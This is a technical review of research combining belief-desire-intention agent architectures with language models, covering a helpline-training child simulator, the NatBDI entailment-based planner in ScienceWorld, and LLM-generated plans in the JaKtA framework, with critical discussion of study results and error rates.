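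The same four people rated 24 replies on a seven-point scale without knowing their source. Eight were prepared replies from the old system, eight were the model's versions, and eight came from the bypass. The model's replies averaged 6.30 and the prepared ones 6.28. The researchers estimated a 0.70 probability that the model's replies were "non-inferior", meaning no more than a tenth of a standard deviation worse. For intent recognition, the probability was 0.87. They describe both figures as "some support", which is fair, since 0.70 leaves a 30% chance that the replies are worse by more than this margin. The raters also agreed poorly with one another, and most of their scores were near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see.

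The second study had 37 participants, whom the researchers recruited online from people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant played the counsellor for fifteen minutes with the old version and fifteen minutes with the new one, in random order and with different bullying scenarios. Afterwards they answered questionnaires on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Measure | With language model | Rules only | Probability that the new version scores higher |
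|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.975 |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.905 |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | 0.845 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.988 |
| Overall experience | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.991 |

When asked to choose, 26 of the 37 preferred the version with the language model.

The evidence that the new version is more engaging than the old one is weak. The probability is 0.845, which leaves about a one-in-six chance that it is no more engaging, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.149 to 0.465. Al Owayyed and colleagues also preregistered conventional significance tests with a threshold of 0.05, and report the results in a footnote. The differences in human-like behaviour (p = 0.04) and attitude (p = 0.02) were significant, but those in engagement (p = 0.29) and natural behaviour (p = 0.18), one of the two measures of believability,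 were not. They suggest that both versions scored so high on engagement because helping a distressed child is absorbing in itself, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers delayed each of the old version's replies by 15 to 25 seconds to match the slow language model, and this probably favoured the new version. The delay isolates the effect of what the child says, but a helpline choosing between the two versions would also have to consider that the rule-based child can presumably answer much faster. Several participants complained about slow replies in both conditions.

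Neither study measured whether anyone became a better counsellor. Denga says the system is for "effectively training" counsellors, but participants rated only their impressions of a chat. An earlier study of the rule-based version, *Lilobot*, measured counsellors' confidence in their own counselling. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it fell after training, particularly after training with Lilobot. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad for someone who was overconfident, but the result suggests that making the simulated child more believable may not make the training more instructive.

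### Whether the child is "controlled"

*Controlled Yet Natural* has both control and naturalness in its title, but its studies test only naturalness. Al Owayyed and colleagues use "control" to mean that the BDI program still represents the child's state and enforces the five phases, so that the conversation serves its teaching purpose. They conclude that their hybrid "maintained pedagogical control over the conversational structure", but this describes how they designed the system. They don't report how many messages took the bypass, how often a reply contradicted the child's current desire, or whether trainees who ignored the five phases had a harder time than those who followed them.

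The ratings in the first study could have covered part of this but did not. The raters judged whether a reply was coherent English, fitted a conversation about bullying, answered the previous message and made sense. A reply can meet all these criteria and still be wrong for the child at that point in the conversation. For example, if Lilo suddenly confessed something before she trusted the trainee, her reply would be coherent, but the trainee would learn that rapport hardly matters.

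In their comments, seven participants complained of abrupt endings with the old version and three with the new one. Al Owayyed and colleagues attribute some of these endings to the rules working as intended, since the child is supposed to leave when the trainee strays from the counselling model. The drop in complaints might mean that Llama detected good counselling that Rasa missed, or that the bypass kept the chat going when the rules no longer influenced it. Reading the conversation logs would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

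A test of control would also need a version without the BDI program. Both versions in the experiment contain it, so the results can show only what the language model adds to it. To measure what the BDI program adds to a language model, some participants would have to talk to a child played by Llama alone, with the five phases described in its prompt. Al Owayyed and colleagues argue against replacing the BDI program in this way, saying that language models are not trained to turn messages into structured mental states. The argument is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

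### An early dialogue agent

*Modeling a Conversational Agent using BDI Framework* (Ichida and Meneguzzi, 2023) describes one of the earlier combinations of BDI agents with learned language processing. Ichida and Meneguzzi were concerned that pretrained language models, though very good at recognising what people say, made it hard to see why a system answers as it does. They wanted a dialogue agent whose reasons for answering a person could read.

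Ichida and Meneguzzi's agent is a task-oriented dialogue system, which helps a user complete a specific task. Such systems are often pipelines. One component extracts the user's request from a sentence, another tracks the request through the conversation, a "dialogue policy" chooses the next move, and a last component puts that move into words. Ichida and Meneguzzi used existing components to handle the language and the BDI agent's intention selection as the dialogue policy. The BDI program therefore decides, for example, whether to ask for a missing date or make an offer.

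Gatti and colleagues report that the agent runs on python-agentspeak, a Python version of AgentSpeak. A sentence can therefore affect the agent's choice only after some component has turned it into a symbolic statement, such as `wants(user, table, friday)` for a restaurant booking. If the agent then asks how many people are coming, a developer can look up the belief and the goal that led to the question.

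Ichida and Meneguzzi compared their agent with a pipeline dialogue model and concluded that the combination can produce "efficient and scrutable" dialogue systems. "Scrutable" here means that the developer can inspect the agent's actual data structures instead of relying on a language model's explanation, which might misreport them. But the step from sentence to belief remains as opaque as before. If the user asked for Friday and the agent believes Thursday, the developer can see why the agent offers a table on Thursday and can trace the error to that step, but can't see what caused it.

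The architecture in Ichida's doctoral thesis, *A BDI-based architecture for autonomous agents in textual environments* (2025), lets developers instruct the agent itself in ordinary language, an approach that began with NatBDI.

### What a mistranslation can cause

When `goto` is the only command, a wrong translation sends the robot to the wrong place or moves it when it should have stayed still, which could injure someone. Because every error takes the same form, a run-time check of a few lines can limit the damage by rejecting any destination outside a permitted area, regardless of what the user said or how the model translated it. A user in the same room will also notice when the robot sets off in the wrong direction, but a remote operator may notice too late.

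A wrong intent in the helpline agent can't hurt anyone physically, but it is harder to spot. There are only 38 intents, so a designer could work out what each would do to the child's beliefs if the model chose it by mistake. But the beliefs persist, so if the model misclassifies a careful question as a direct suggestion, Lilo may trust the trainee less for the rest of the chat, or leave. The trainee sees only the replies and will probably conclude that the question was bad counselling.

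In more open dialogue, no one can list the possible errors in advance. A task-oriented agent may have only a few kinds of request but many names, dates and places to put into them. ChatBDI also takes its formulas from whichever agent it is talking to. Checking that a request is well formed won't catch a wrong date, so the usual remedy is to repeat the request to the user before acting on it. This works best if a fixed template produces the sentence from the agent's belief, because a language model could write "Friday" when the belief contains "Thursday".

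The bypass is most open in the helpline agent, Lilobot, where a message that can't be classified never becomes a symbol. The old version answered such messages with a stock sentence, which was often out of place and so showed the trainee that something had gone wrong. The new version answers them fluently, so the trainee can't tell that the BDI program never received the message.

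## Judging whether a plan applies: NatBDI

NatBDI's beliefs and plans are English sentences, whereas ChatBDI and the helpline agent convert what people write into symbols before the BDI program can use it. Within NatBDI's reasoning cycle, a language model judges whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, who describe the system in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (2024), designed it to let developers who don't know a language such as AgentSpeak instruct the agent in ordinary sentences. They also intended new instructions to take effect at once, without the retraining that an agent trained by trial and error would need.

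NatBDI was tested in ScienceWorld, a text game that simulates primary-school science. The game describes a room and its contents, and the player responds with commands such as "open cupboard". There are 30 types of task, including boiling water and finding a plant.

### The IF / CONSIDERING / THEN form

A NatBDI plan has the same three parts as an AgentSpeak plan. Slightly reworded, the paper's plan for getting a metal pot reads:

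```
IF your task is to fetch the metal pot
CONSIDERING you are in the kitchen
    AND you see a closed cupboard
THEN:
open the cupboard,
pick up the metal pot
```

The IF line is the trigger, the CONSIDERING lines are the context condition, and the lines after THEN are the body. In AgentSpeak the same plan might look like this:

```
+!have(metal_pot) : in(kitchen) & closed(cupboard)
    <- open(cupboard); take(metal_pot).
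```

The capitalised keywords are fixed, and the developer writes free English between them. A step in the body is normally a command for the game, but a step that begins with PLAN TO sets a new goal. For example, a plan for melting water can contain the step "PLAN TO fetch the metal pot", and the interpreter then looks for a plan with that goal. The interpreter keeps unfinished goals on a stack, as an AgentSpeak interpreter would.

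Earlier systems that accepted plans in restricted English first translated them into logical formulas. NatBDI skips this translation. Without formulas to match, it needs another way to determine whether "this room is called the kitchen" satisfies the condition "you are in the kitchen".

### Overwriting the beliefs

After every action, ScienceWorld returns a text describing the current room, what the agent is carrying and the effect of the action. NatBDI splits the text into sentences and stores each one as a belief. It replaces the old belief base with these beliefs, without comparing the two.

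NatBDI overwrites its beliefs with each new text because conflicts between sentences are hard to detect. When a symbolic agent opens the cupboard, its program can delete the exact entry `closed(cupboard)`. If NatBDI only added sentences, it would hold both "the cupboard door is closed" and "the cupboard door is open", and nothing in the program would mark them as incompatible. Overwriting avoids this as long as each new text describes the whole situation. ScienceWorld's texts describe the whole situation in the room the agent is in.

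Overwriting also stops the agent from acting on beliefs about a room it has left. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of text games for testing language models, gives an example of this mistake in ScienceWorld. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the whole game history in its context, walked from the workshop to the kitchen and then tried to take a red wire it had found in the workshop. NatBDI would have overwritten the sentence about the wire by then.

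But the agent also loses useful information this way. Once it leaves the kitchen, it no longer has any belief about the metal pot, so a plan that starts in the hallway cannot depend on where the agent last saw the pot. The developer has to write the location into the plan, as in the example, which assumes that the pot is in the cupboard. A robot whose camera covers only part of a room would lose its belief about the stove whenever it turned away. Ichida and colleagues suggest adding a memory in future work, and note that the belief base would then keep growing unless something prunes it.

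### The entailment test

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers call the third case "neutral".

The standard for entailment is informal. In an example that Ichida and colleagues discuss, the premise is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow, and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. Most readers would accept the inference, so it counts as entailment, although strictly the airlines might have seen the increase without reporting it. This tolerance lets NatBDI connect differently worded sentences, but it can also lead NatBDI to accept an inference that is usually right but wrong in the case at hand. For example, most people would accept that a stove is getting hot if someone has turned it on, but some ScienceWorld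 tasks contain a broken stove.

For its main experiments, NatBDI uses RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model was further trained on MultiNLI, a large set of labelled sentence pairs. It takes a belief as the premise and a condition as the hypothesis, and outputs only a label: "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". NatBDI counts "entailment" as yes and the other two as no.

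To test a plan, the agent pairs every condition with every belief. In the paper's kitchen example there are two of each, so the model gives four answers:

| Condition | Belief: "this room is called the kitchen" | Belief: "you see a cupboard, the cupboard door is closed" | At least one yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you are in the kitchen" | yes | no | yes |
| "you see a closed cupboard" | no | yes | yes |

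A condition holds if at least one belief in its row entails it, and the plan applies if all its conditions hold. With B for the set of beliefs and C for the set of conditions, the rule is:

```
plan applies  ⇔  for every c in C there is some b in B with nli(b, c) = yes
```

Both rows contain a yes, so the plan for the metal pot applies. The first yes shows the advantage over symbols, because the model connects the two sentences without an extra rule. In AgentSpeak, a programmer would have to write a rule to connect `in(kitchen)` in the plan with the percept `room_name(kitchen)`.

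The rule handles missing information more cautiously than the beer robot's condition `not limit_passed`, which lets the robot keep serving when the counter breaks. NatBDI's plan template has AND but no NOT, so a developer would have to write a sentence such as "the owner is still under the limit", and some belief would have to support it. If the counter reported nothing, the condition would fail and the beer plan would not apply.

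NatBDI treats the label "contradiction" the same as "neutral", so a belief that contradicts a plan's condition can't stop the condition from holding. Suppose the model correctly finds that the belief that the owner has had too many beers contradicts the condition, but wrongly finds that another belief entails it. The condition then holds, because one entailment is enough. Since the model already outputs "contradiction" as a separate label, a designer could use it as a veto.

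### When no plan applies

When an ordinary BDI agent would do nothing, NatBDI hands control to a deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN). This second program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tried commands in the game and became more likely to choose those that earned points. Ichida and colleagues trained one DRRN for each type of task, and describe the method as the best available for ScienceWorld at the time.

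The DRRN supplies one command at a time, and the interpreter treats each command as a single-step plan. The interpreter also uses the DRRN when the agent cannot complete a plan it has started, for instance because no plan applies to one of its subgoals. To keep a badly trained DRRN from running forever, the interpreter stops it after a fixed number of turns, 50 in the experiments.

The fallback makes the entailment test a weaker safeguard. If the beer counter broke down, the beer plan would not apply, but a DRRN rewarded for serving beer might bring one anyway. Nothing in the plan library would prevent this, because each plan's conditions restrict only that plan.

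### How errors combine

Ichida and colleagues don't report how often the model misjudged their own sentence pairs. A calculation that uses made-up rates and assumes independent errors still shows how the rule turns small error rates into larger ones.

Take a condition that is false, and suppose the model wrongly answers yes for 1% of pairs. With ten beliefs, the condition passes if even one of the ten answers is a false yes:

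```
1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096
```

So the false condition passes about 9.6% of the time. The risk grows as the agent sees more. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the ScienceWorld kitchen description lists 17 items and three doors. With twenty beliefs, the false condition passes about 18% of the time.

Now take a plan with three conditions, all true, and suppose the model misses each one 5% of the time. The agent wrongly rejects the plan if the model misses any of the three:

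```
1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 0.143
```

This happens about 14% of the time. With ten beliefs, the model accepts a plan with two false conditions only about 0.9% of the time (0.096 × 0.096), so adding conditions helps prevent the agent from choosing the wrong plan. But each added condition is also one more that the model can miss when the plan is right.

Errors also compound across subgoals. In the experiments, the agent used an average of 5.67 plans for one melting task. If a task needs six plans with three conditions each, and the agent accepts each correct plan 86% of the time, it will accept all six about 40% of the time.

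Real errors are correlated. The model's parameters are fixed, so it should give the same answer whenever it receives the same two sentences, and it will probably make similar mistakes about similar sentences. For example, a false yes for the fridge is likely to come with a false yes for the freezer. These clustered errors affect fewer than 9.6% of situations, but they recur whenever those situations arise. Trying again therefore doesn't help the agent, but the developer can reproduce the error and reword the condition.

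### Conditions that depend on two beliefs

Even a perfect model would not make the test equivalent to checking a condition against the whole belief base, because it receives only one belief at a time. Suppose the agent believes these two sentences:

- "The metal pot is in the cupboard."
- "The cupboard is in the kitchen."

The condition "the metal pot is in the kitchen" follows from the two facts together but from neither alone, because the first doesn't specify where the cupboard is and the second doesn't mention the pot. The correct answer for each pair is no, so the row has no yes and the agent rejects the plan. In AgentSpeak, a programmer could write a rule that whatever is in a container is also in the container's room, and the interpreter would use it to combine the two facts.

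The developer can avoid the problem by writing two conditions, one for each belief. But two conditions in NatBDI cannot refer to the same unnamed object, so a plan can apply when it shouldn't. For example, a plan might have the conditions "you see a metal container" and "the container is empty". In a room with a full metal pot and an empty glass cup, the pot supports the first condition and the cup supports the second, so the plan applies although the room has no empty metal container. In AgentSpeak, the programmer would write `metal(X) & empty(X)`, and the shared variable `X` would force both conditions to be about the same object.

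Giving the model all the beliefs at once would solve both problems if it reasoned correctly over the whole set, but the developer would lose the table of separate answers, which shows which belief satisfied which condition. Ichida and colleagues mention an earlier system that judges a statement against a whole set of facts and rules in English, so the approach was already available.

### Results from 2024

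Ichida and colleagues tested two of the 30 task types. In "find", the agent has to pick up a non-living thing and put it in a given container. In "melt", it has to find a substance, put it in a suitable container and heat it, which the methods of the time did badly. They ran 75 variations of the first task and nine of the second, with different objects and locations. The scores run from 0 to 1 and include credit for partial progress:

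| Task | Plans in library | Total score | Earned by plans | Earned by DRRN | DRRN actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find | 0 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 50.00 |
| find | 8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 38.00 |
| find | 15 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 24.00 |
| find | 23 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 13.33 |
| find | 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 50.00 |
| melt | 4 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 44.44 |
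| melt | 7 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 33.33 |
| melt | 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 22.22 |
| melt | 13 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 16.67 |

The score of 0.66 without any plans is less impressive than it looks, because the game awards half the points for picking up any non-living thing, and most objects in it are non-living. In "melt", the DRRN got its 0.03 mainly by wandering into the room that contained the substance. More training made no difference in "melt", and too much training lowered the score in "find".

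With the full library, the DRRN fallback contributed nothing. The last column suggests how often it took over. For "melt", an average of 16.67 actions over nine runs makes 150 in total, the equivalent of three runs of 50 turns. Apparently the plans failed in three of the nine variations, and the DRRN then used up its turns without adding to the score. The same calculation gives six failures in the 75 "find" variations. With so few "melt" runs, the improvement from 10 to 13 plans corresponds to only one fewer failed run.

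The comparison shows that correct plans help a great deal in "melt", but not that people without programming experience can write them. Ichida and colleagues built the plans from step-by-step solutions supplied by ScienceWorld's creators, and a search program generated the plans for walking between rooms. Someone who worked out the solution alone might write worse plans, or phrase them in ways the model handles less well.

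In a second experiment they kept the full plan library and replaced the entailment model with smaller ones:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Score in "find" | Score in "melt" | Errors per run, find / melt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.37 / 1.00 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.67 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.08 / 0.33 |

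The plans are identical in all three rows, so the drop in score comes from the model's judgements. MiniLM's accuracy is less than nine percentage points below RoBERTa's, but its "melt" score is about a third as high. This is probably because "melt" has longer chains of plans, where one wrong answer about a subgoal prevents the agent from reaching any later subgoals. In "find", the agent with MiniLM and 30 good plans scored 0.69, barely more than the DRRN with no plans, though that score may leave out points from the fallback.

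The MultiNLI figures can't replace a measurement on the game's own sentences. These may be easier than the test set because they are short, with about seven to eleven words in an average belief and four or five in a condition. Confusing "neutral" with "contradiction" also does no harm in NatBDI. The RoBERTa version processed 1,076 sentence pairs for "find" and 790 for "melt". A person could have labelled these in a day or two to separate the model's errors from gaps in the plan library. Ichida and colleagues attribute the missing points in "melt" to such gaps, including the lack of a plan for a broken stove. That is plausible, but the smaller models' results show that entailment errors can also make the agent lose points.

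The NatBDI paper reports a check on whether the model might simply be matching words. Inference models are known to use this shortcut, which would be dangerous with conditions such as "the owner has not passed the limit", because the opposite sentence has almost the same words. In the pairs that RoBERTa accepted, the reported average overlap is only 0.40 words in "find" and 1.21 in "melt". However, the paper defines overlap in two conflicting ways, and the matching pairs in its kitchen example share two and five words. The check is weak evidence against word matching, and it doesn't show whether the accepted pairs were correct.

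### ScienceWorld in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have since become good at ScienceWorld without plans. In the results Cui and colleagues first published in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 82.3 out of 100 across all 30 task types, with three sentences of instructions that gave no advice on science or the layout of the rooms. In the December 2026 version, the ten best models average between 90 and 96, and Cui and colleagues describe the top models as "near ceiling".

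These averages are not directly comparable with NatBDI's scores. Cui and colleagues use one variation of each task and allow 100 steps, whereas the 0.67 for "melt" is an average over nine variations of a single difficult task. The papers also use different game settings. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with all of ScienceWorld's simplifications switched on, so the agent can teleport to any room and finds every container already open. NatBDI has plans for walking from room to room and opening the cupboard, which suggests that its agent had to do both.

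Small models still do badly on their own. *InsightEmb* (2026), a study of how agents can retrieve advice from earlier attempts, reports that Qwen3-8B completed only 2.4% of 500 ScienceWorld tasks without such advice. This figure counts only complete successes, so an average score for the same runs would be higher. NatBDI, however, did well at "find" on a single consumer graphics card with RoBERTa-large, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters as Qwen3-8B.

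As of 2026, a developer who only wants a high score in ScienceWorld can use a large model and write no plans. A developer might still choose NatBDI because it runs on cheap hardware, and because they can read its plans and change one without affecting the rest.

### What the authors claim

Ichida and colleagues describe the agent's mental state as open to scrutiny, since anyone who reads English can read its beliefs. If the agent opens the cupboard at the wrong moment, the developer can use the table of answers to trace the mistake to a belief and the condition it satisfied, but cannot tell why the model accepted that pair. Bădică and colleagues repeat the transparency claim in their survey and consider English beliefs closer to human thinking than "dry symbolic literals". English beliefs are easier to read, but their effect depends on how the model interprets them. The program fixes the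 effect of `closed(cupboard)` on an AgentSpeak agent, whereas a reader may understand "the cupboard door is closed" perfectly and still predict the wrong plan.

They also write that hand-written plans help to "avoid unintended conduct". When the right plan applies, the agent follows the developer's steps. But the experiments measured points, not whether the agent did anything the developer hadn't wanted. If the model wrongly accepts a plan, the agent can start it in the wrong situation, and if the model wrongly rejects one, control can pass to the DRRN, whose behaviour no developer specified.

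Neither claim is about formal verification. The paper reports no proof or model checking. The abstract of Ichida's thesis, *A BDI-based architecture for autonomous agents in textual environments*, describes the agent as "transparent and human-understandable" but does not mention verification. Any proof about which plan the agent selects would need an assumption about the model's answers.

Ichida and colleagues say they tested only two of the 30 task types because they had to write plans for each task. A research group in Utah also criticises hand-written plans. Ichida and colleagues hope future agents will learn plans from data, which developers could then revise.

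NatBDI has its own interpreter, written from scratch in Python, so the tools for existing BDI languages don't work with it. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026) is a proposal for a student project at the University of Manchester to reimplement the approach in the Jason, Gwendolen or SimpleBDI framework and test it on more ScienceWorld tasks. The proposal doesn't mention verification, though Gwendolen has a model checker that could be used on the parts of the agent that don't rely on a language model. If time allows, the student would also add another fallback, in which an agent without a suitable plan asks the user what to do and stores the answer as a new plan.

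## Writing new plans while the agent runs

Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues at the University of Bologna built an agent that asks a language model for a plan when it has no suitable one. They presented it at ECAI 2025 in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*. The model writes complete plans, which the agent adds to its plan library and can reuse. NatBDI, by contrast, could only choose among plans its developers had supplied.

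Earlier attempts to give BDI agents new plans mostly relied on classical planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a desired one. Such a planner needs a formal description of when each action is possible and what it changes, and BDI programs rarely contain one. A BDI interpreter uses `move(north)` only as a name for the code that drives the robot. But programmers usually give actions names that describe them in ordinary English, and Ciatto and colleagues want the language model to plan from these names.

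The names therefore matter a great deal. In a master's thesis that has the same title as the paper and describes the same prototype, Battistini (2025) cites tests of GPT-4 on block-stacking problems. With one worked example in the prompt, the model solved 34.3% of the problems, but only 4.3% after the testers replaced the names of the actions and objects with arbitrary words.

### The cognitive hourglass

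Two of the Bologna researchers had argued for this kind of combination a year earlier. *The Cognitive Hourglass* (Ricci, Mariani and colleagues, 2024) starts from the design of the internet, where a single Internet Protocol connects many kinds of network below it to many applications above it, like the narrow neck of an hourglass. An email program can therefore work the same way whether its messages travel by cable or by radio.

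Ricci and colleagues want a similar neck, or narrow middle layer, for agents. Language models, Jason programs and any other technology for building agents would sit below it, and the people and applications that use the agents would sit above it. The neck would consist of a few concepts: wishes (goals), hows (plans), constraints (rules that plans must respect), whys (explanations) and whats (facts or beliefs). They object to what they call "eliminativism", the attitude that such concepts become unnecessary once the technology underneath works. They point out that chemists still use the laws of bonding even though chemical bonds depend on physics.

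The analogy with chemistry supports keeping goals and plans as a vocabulary for engineers, but it is less helpful on whether a language model can be trusted to use those terms correctly. The laws of bonding predict what atoms do, whereas a model can label something a plan for reaching home when following it would never get the agent there. The 2024 paper is a proposal without an implementation, and it leaves the design of the neck open. It lists "generative BDI architectures" as a research direction. These keep the BDI reasoning cycle and use generative AI at key steps. One example is the plan generator, where the agent sends the model a goal and receives a plan.

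### When the agent asks for a plan

Ciatto and colleagues built their prototype in JaKtA, short for "Jason-like Kotlin Agents". JaKtA lets developers write AgentSpeak-style agents inside Kotlin, a general-purpose programming language, which makes it fairly easy to extend. They added a "plan generation procedure" that takes a goal and returns one or more plans, at least one of which has that goal as its trigger.

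The procedure can start in two ways. The programmer can put the action `generate_plan` in the body of a plan, so that the agent requests a new plan at that point. Anyone who reads the plan library can then see which goals depend on the language model. The interpreter can also start the procedure automatically when the agent has no applicable plan for an event. If the model then fails to produce a plan, the goal fails, as it would have without the procedure.

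The prototype's automatic version is narrower than this. According to Battistini, it calls the model only if the library contains no plan at all for the goal. If there are plans but their context conditions don't hold, the prototype only logs the reasons. The difference would matter for a beer robot that had a plan for bringing beer but none for refusing. Once the limit had passed, the plan for bringing beer would no longer apply. Under the broader rule, the robot would then call a language model for another way to get the owner a beer, while under the prototype's rule it would only log why the plan didn't apply.

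Battistini also sketches a third way, in which a background process looks for goals that lack plans and has the model write those plans in advance. The agent would wait less, but an intention could still fail if its plan wasn't ready in time. The prototype doesn't include this version. In Battistini's tests, the model took about 1.5 seconds to reply on average and 6.1 seconds at most. Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so that the agent can keep reacting to other events.

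### The prompt and the reply

The prototype builds part of the prompt from the agent's own data. This part states the goal and what it means, and lists the agent's actions, its current beliefs and goals, and the kinds of belief and goal it could have. The last list is useful because a good plan may have to test for an obstacle even when none is nearby. The rest of the prompt is the same every time. It explains what a BDI agent is, how a plan works and what form the reply must take, and gives general advice such as breaking a task into smaller ones.

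The programmer has to explain the names in plain English. JaKtA now has a construct for attaching a sentence to each kind of belief, goal or action. For example, the programmer can explain that `there_is(Object, Direction)` means there is an object in the given direction. Ciatto and colleagues don't want to generate these sentences automatically, because generated sentences might not match what the programmer meant.

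The model replies in YAML, a common text format for structured data. Language models have seen far more YAML than AgentSpeak. A plan for moving to an object that the robot can already see looks like this:

```
EVENT: achieve reach(X)
CONDITIONS:
  - there_is(X, D)
OPERATIONS:
  - execute move(D)
```

A parser that uses no language model turns the three parts into a trigger, a context condition and a body. The word before each operation marks it as an action (`execute`), a new goal (`achieve` or `test`) or a change to the belief base (`add`, `remove` or `update`).

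The generated plans have to meet four constraints:

1. No two of them may have the same trigger and the same context condition.
2. They should use goals and beliefs the agent already knows, where these help.
3. They may also use new goals and beliefs.
4. They may not use actions the agent doesn't know.

The fourth constraint exists because an action needs code that operates the hardware, and the model doesn't write that code. A new goal needs only a plan, which the agent can request in the same way. But no sensor will report a new belief, so a plan that depends on one can apply only if something else in the program adds that belief.

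The agent can perform only actions it already had, whatever plans the model writes, but some of those actions can do damage in the wrong place. In one reply that Battistini reproduces, DeepSeek V3 wrote a plan for a robot that has just arrived home, and its only step is `stop()`, which stops the whole agent. That is fine if getting home is the agent's only goal, but a household robot with the same plan would stop responding to its owner once it got home.

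### Reaching home

The paper's running example is a robot on a grid. It perceives only its own cell and the eight around it, and has beliefs such as `free(north)` and `there_is(box, north_east)`. Its goal is `reach(home)`, home is out of sight, and its plan library is empty. The interpreter calls the model, which might reply with the first three of these plans (here in AgentSpeak, with shorter variable names):

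```
1  +!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
2  +!reach(X) : there_is(X, D)     <- move(D).
3  +!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _) <- ?random_free_dir(D);
                                      move(D); !reach(X).

4  +?random_free_dir(D) : free(D) & D \== here.
```

Plan 1 has no body, because a robot that is already at the object has nothing left to do. Plan 2 moves the robot to an object in a neighbouring cell. If the object is out of sight, Plan 3 picks a free direction, moves the robot one cell and tries again. All three use the variable `X`, so they would work for a box as well as for home.

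Since the robot can't see home, it selects plan 3. The first step, `?random_free_dir(D)`, is a test goal, which asks the agent to find something out. The model invented this goal and the agent has no plan for it, so the interpreter calls the model again and receives plan 4, which looks for a belief that some direction other than `here` is free. If the robot believes `free(north)`, `D` becomes `north` and the robot moves there. It then adopts `reach(home)` again. If home is now in a neighbouring cell, plan 2 completes the goal. The model didn't have to work out the whole route, and it could leave the choice of direction for later.

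Despite its name, `random_free_dir`, Plan 4 accepts any free direction, and an interpreter that takes the first matching belief, as Jason normally does, will not choose at random. For example, ignoring diagonal moves, if the interpreter finds north first, then west, east and south, a robot on an otherwise empty grid walks north to the edge and then west into the corner. It then steps east, finds west free again, and returns to the corner. Unless home comes into view on the way, it will repeat these two moves forever. Every step in this loop succeeds, and a reader who trusted the plan's name would probably miss the fault.

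### Twenty runs on one task

Ciatto and colleagues tested the automatic version on this one task, with five runs for each of four models. The models came out between December 2024 and April 2025, so they are well behind those of late 2026. The last three columns give averages per run:

| Model | Runs that reached home | New goals | Misused goals | Misused beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
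| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Five runs are too few to rank the models reliably. A model that succeeds 60% of the time, as Claude did here, would still succeed in all five runs about one time in thirteen.

A misused goal is an existing goal that the plans use in a way that conflicts with the programmer's description. GPT-4.1 misused a goal once per run on average, more than any other model, yet it was the only model whose robot always got home. The paper gives no detailed explanation, but the two results are compatible because, in Battistini's version of the program, the robot succeeds if it enters the cell that contains home, for whatever reason.

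Suppose a plan contained the goal `reach(north)`, although `reach` takes an object according to its description. The robot would search for an object called "north" and keep wandering without finding one. On a small grid it would probably wander into home sooner or later, and the run would count as a success. In a building, the same misunderstanding could be more serious, because a wandering robot may block a corridor or run out of power.

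The programmer's description can also be at fault. The paper suggests describing `reach` as getting into a situation where the object "is perceived in its surroundings". Taken literally, this would let the robot stop one cell short of home, but plan 1 requires it to be in the home cell. Battistini's prompt describes `reach` more exactly.

To assess the plans' quality separately from their success rate, Ciatto and colleagues had a language model compare them with an expert's plans. They asked it to consider how abstract and general the plans were and how well they followed BDI principles, and to score them from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's plans scored 0.60, and the other models' plans scored below 0.50. The researchers take GPT-4.1's score, together with its success rate, as a sign that its plans are highly reusable. However, the experiment did not test reuse, because no run gave the agent a second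 object to find or a different grid.

Battistini's results are a reason to distrust such scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge and one of the models under test, and it gave its own plans the highest average score, though they had the lowest success rate.

### Battistini's larger test

Battistini ran the task 360 times, with a newer Claude model and a smaller Gemini model than in the paper. The grid had five cells on each side and three obstacles. The robot started in the centre, and home was in a corner. Battistini varied the temperature and the amount of help in the prompt. These are the success rates:

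| Help from the programmer | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Descriptions | 63% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Descriptions and advice | 80% | 80% | 66% | 11% |

The advice included facts about the environment and instructions for using the actions. Without any help, only Claude got home, and it did so in two runs. The names alone were therefore not enough, even when they were as plain as `move` and `obstacle`. With full help, DeepSeek V3 did as well as GPT-4.1, which suggests that the gap between them in the paper was partly due to chance or the set-up.

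In successful runs, the expert's plans took 33 steps on average, DeepSeek V3's took 38, and GPT-4.1's took 1,033. The grid has only 25 cells, so the agent seems to have wandered under GPT-4.1's plans rather than searched purposefully.

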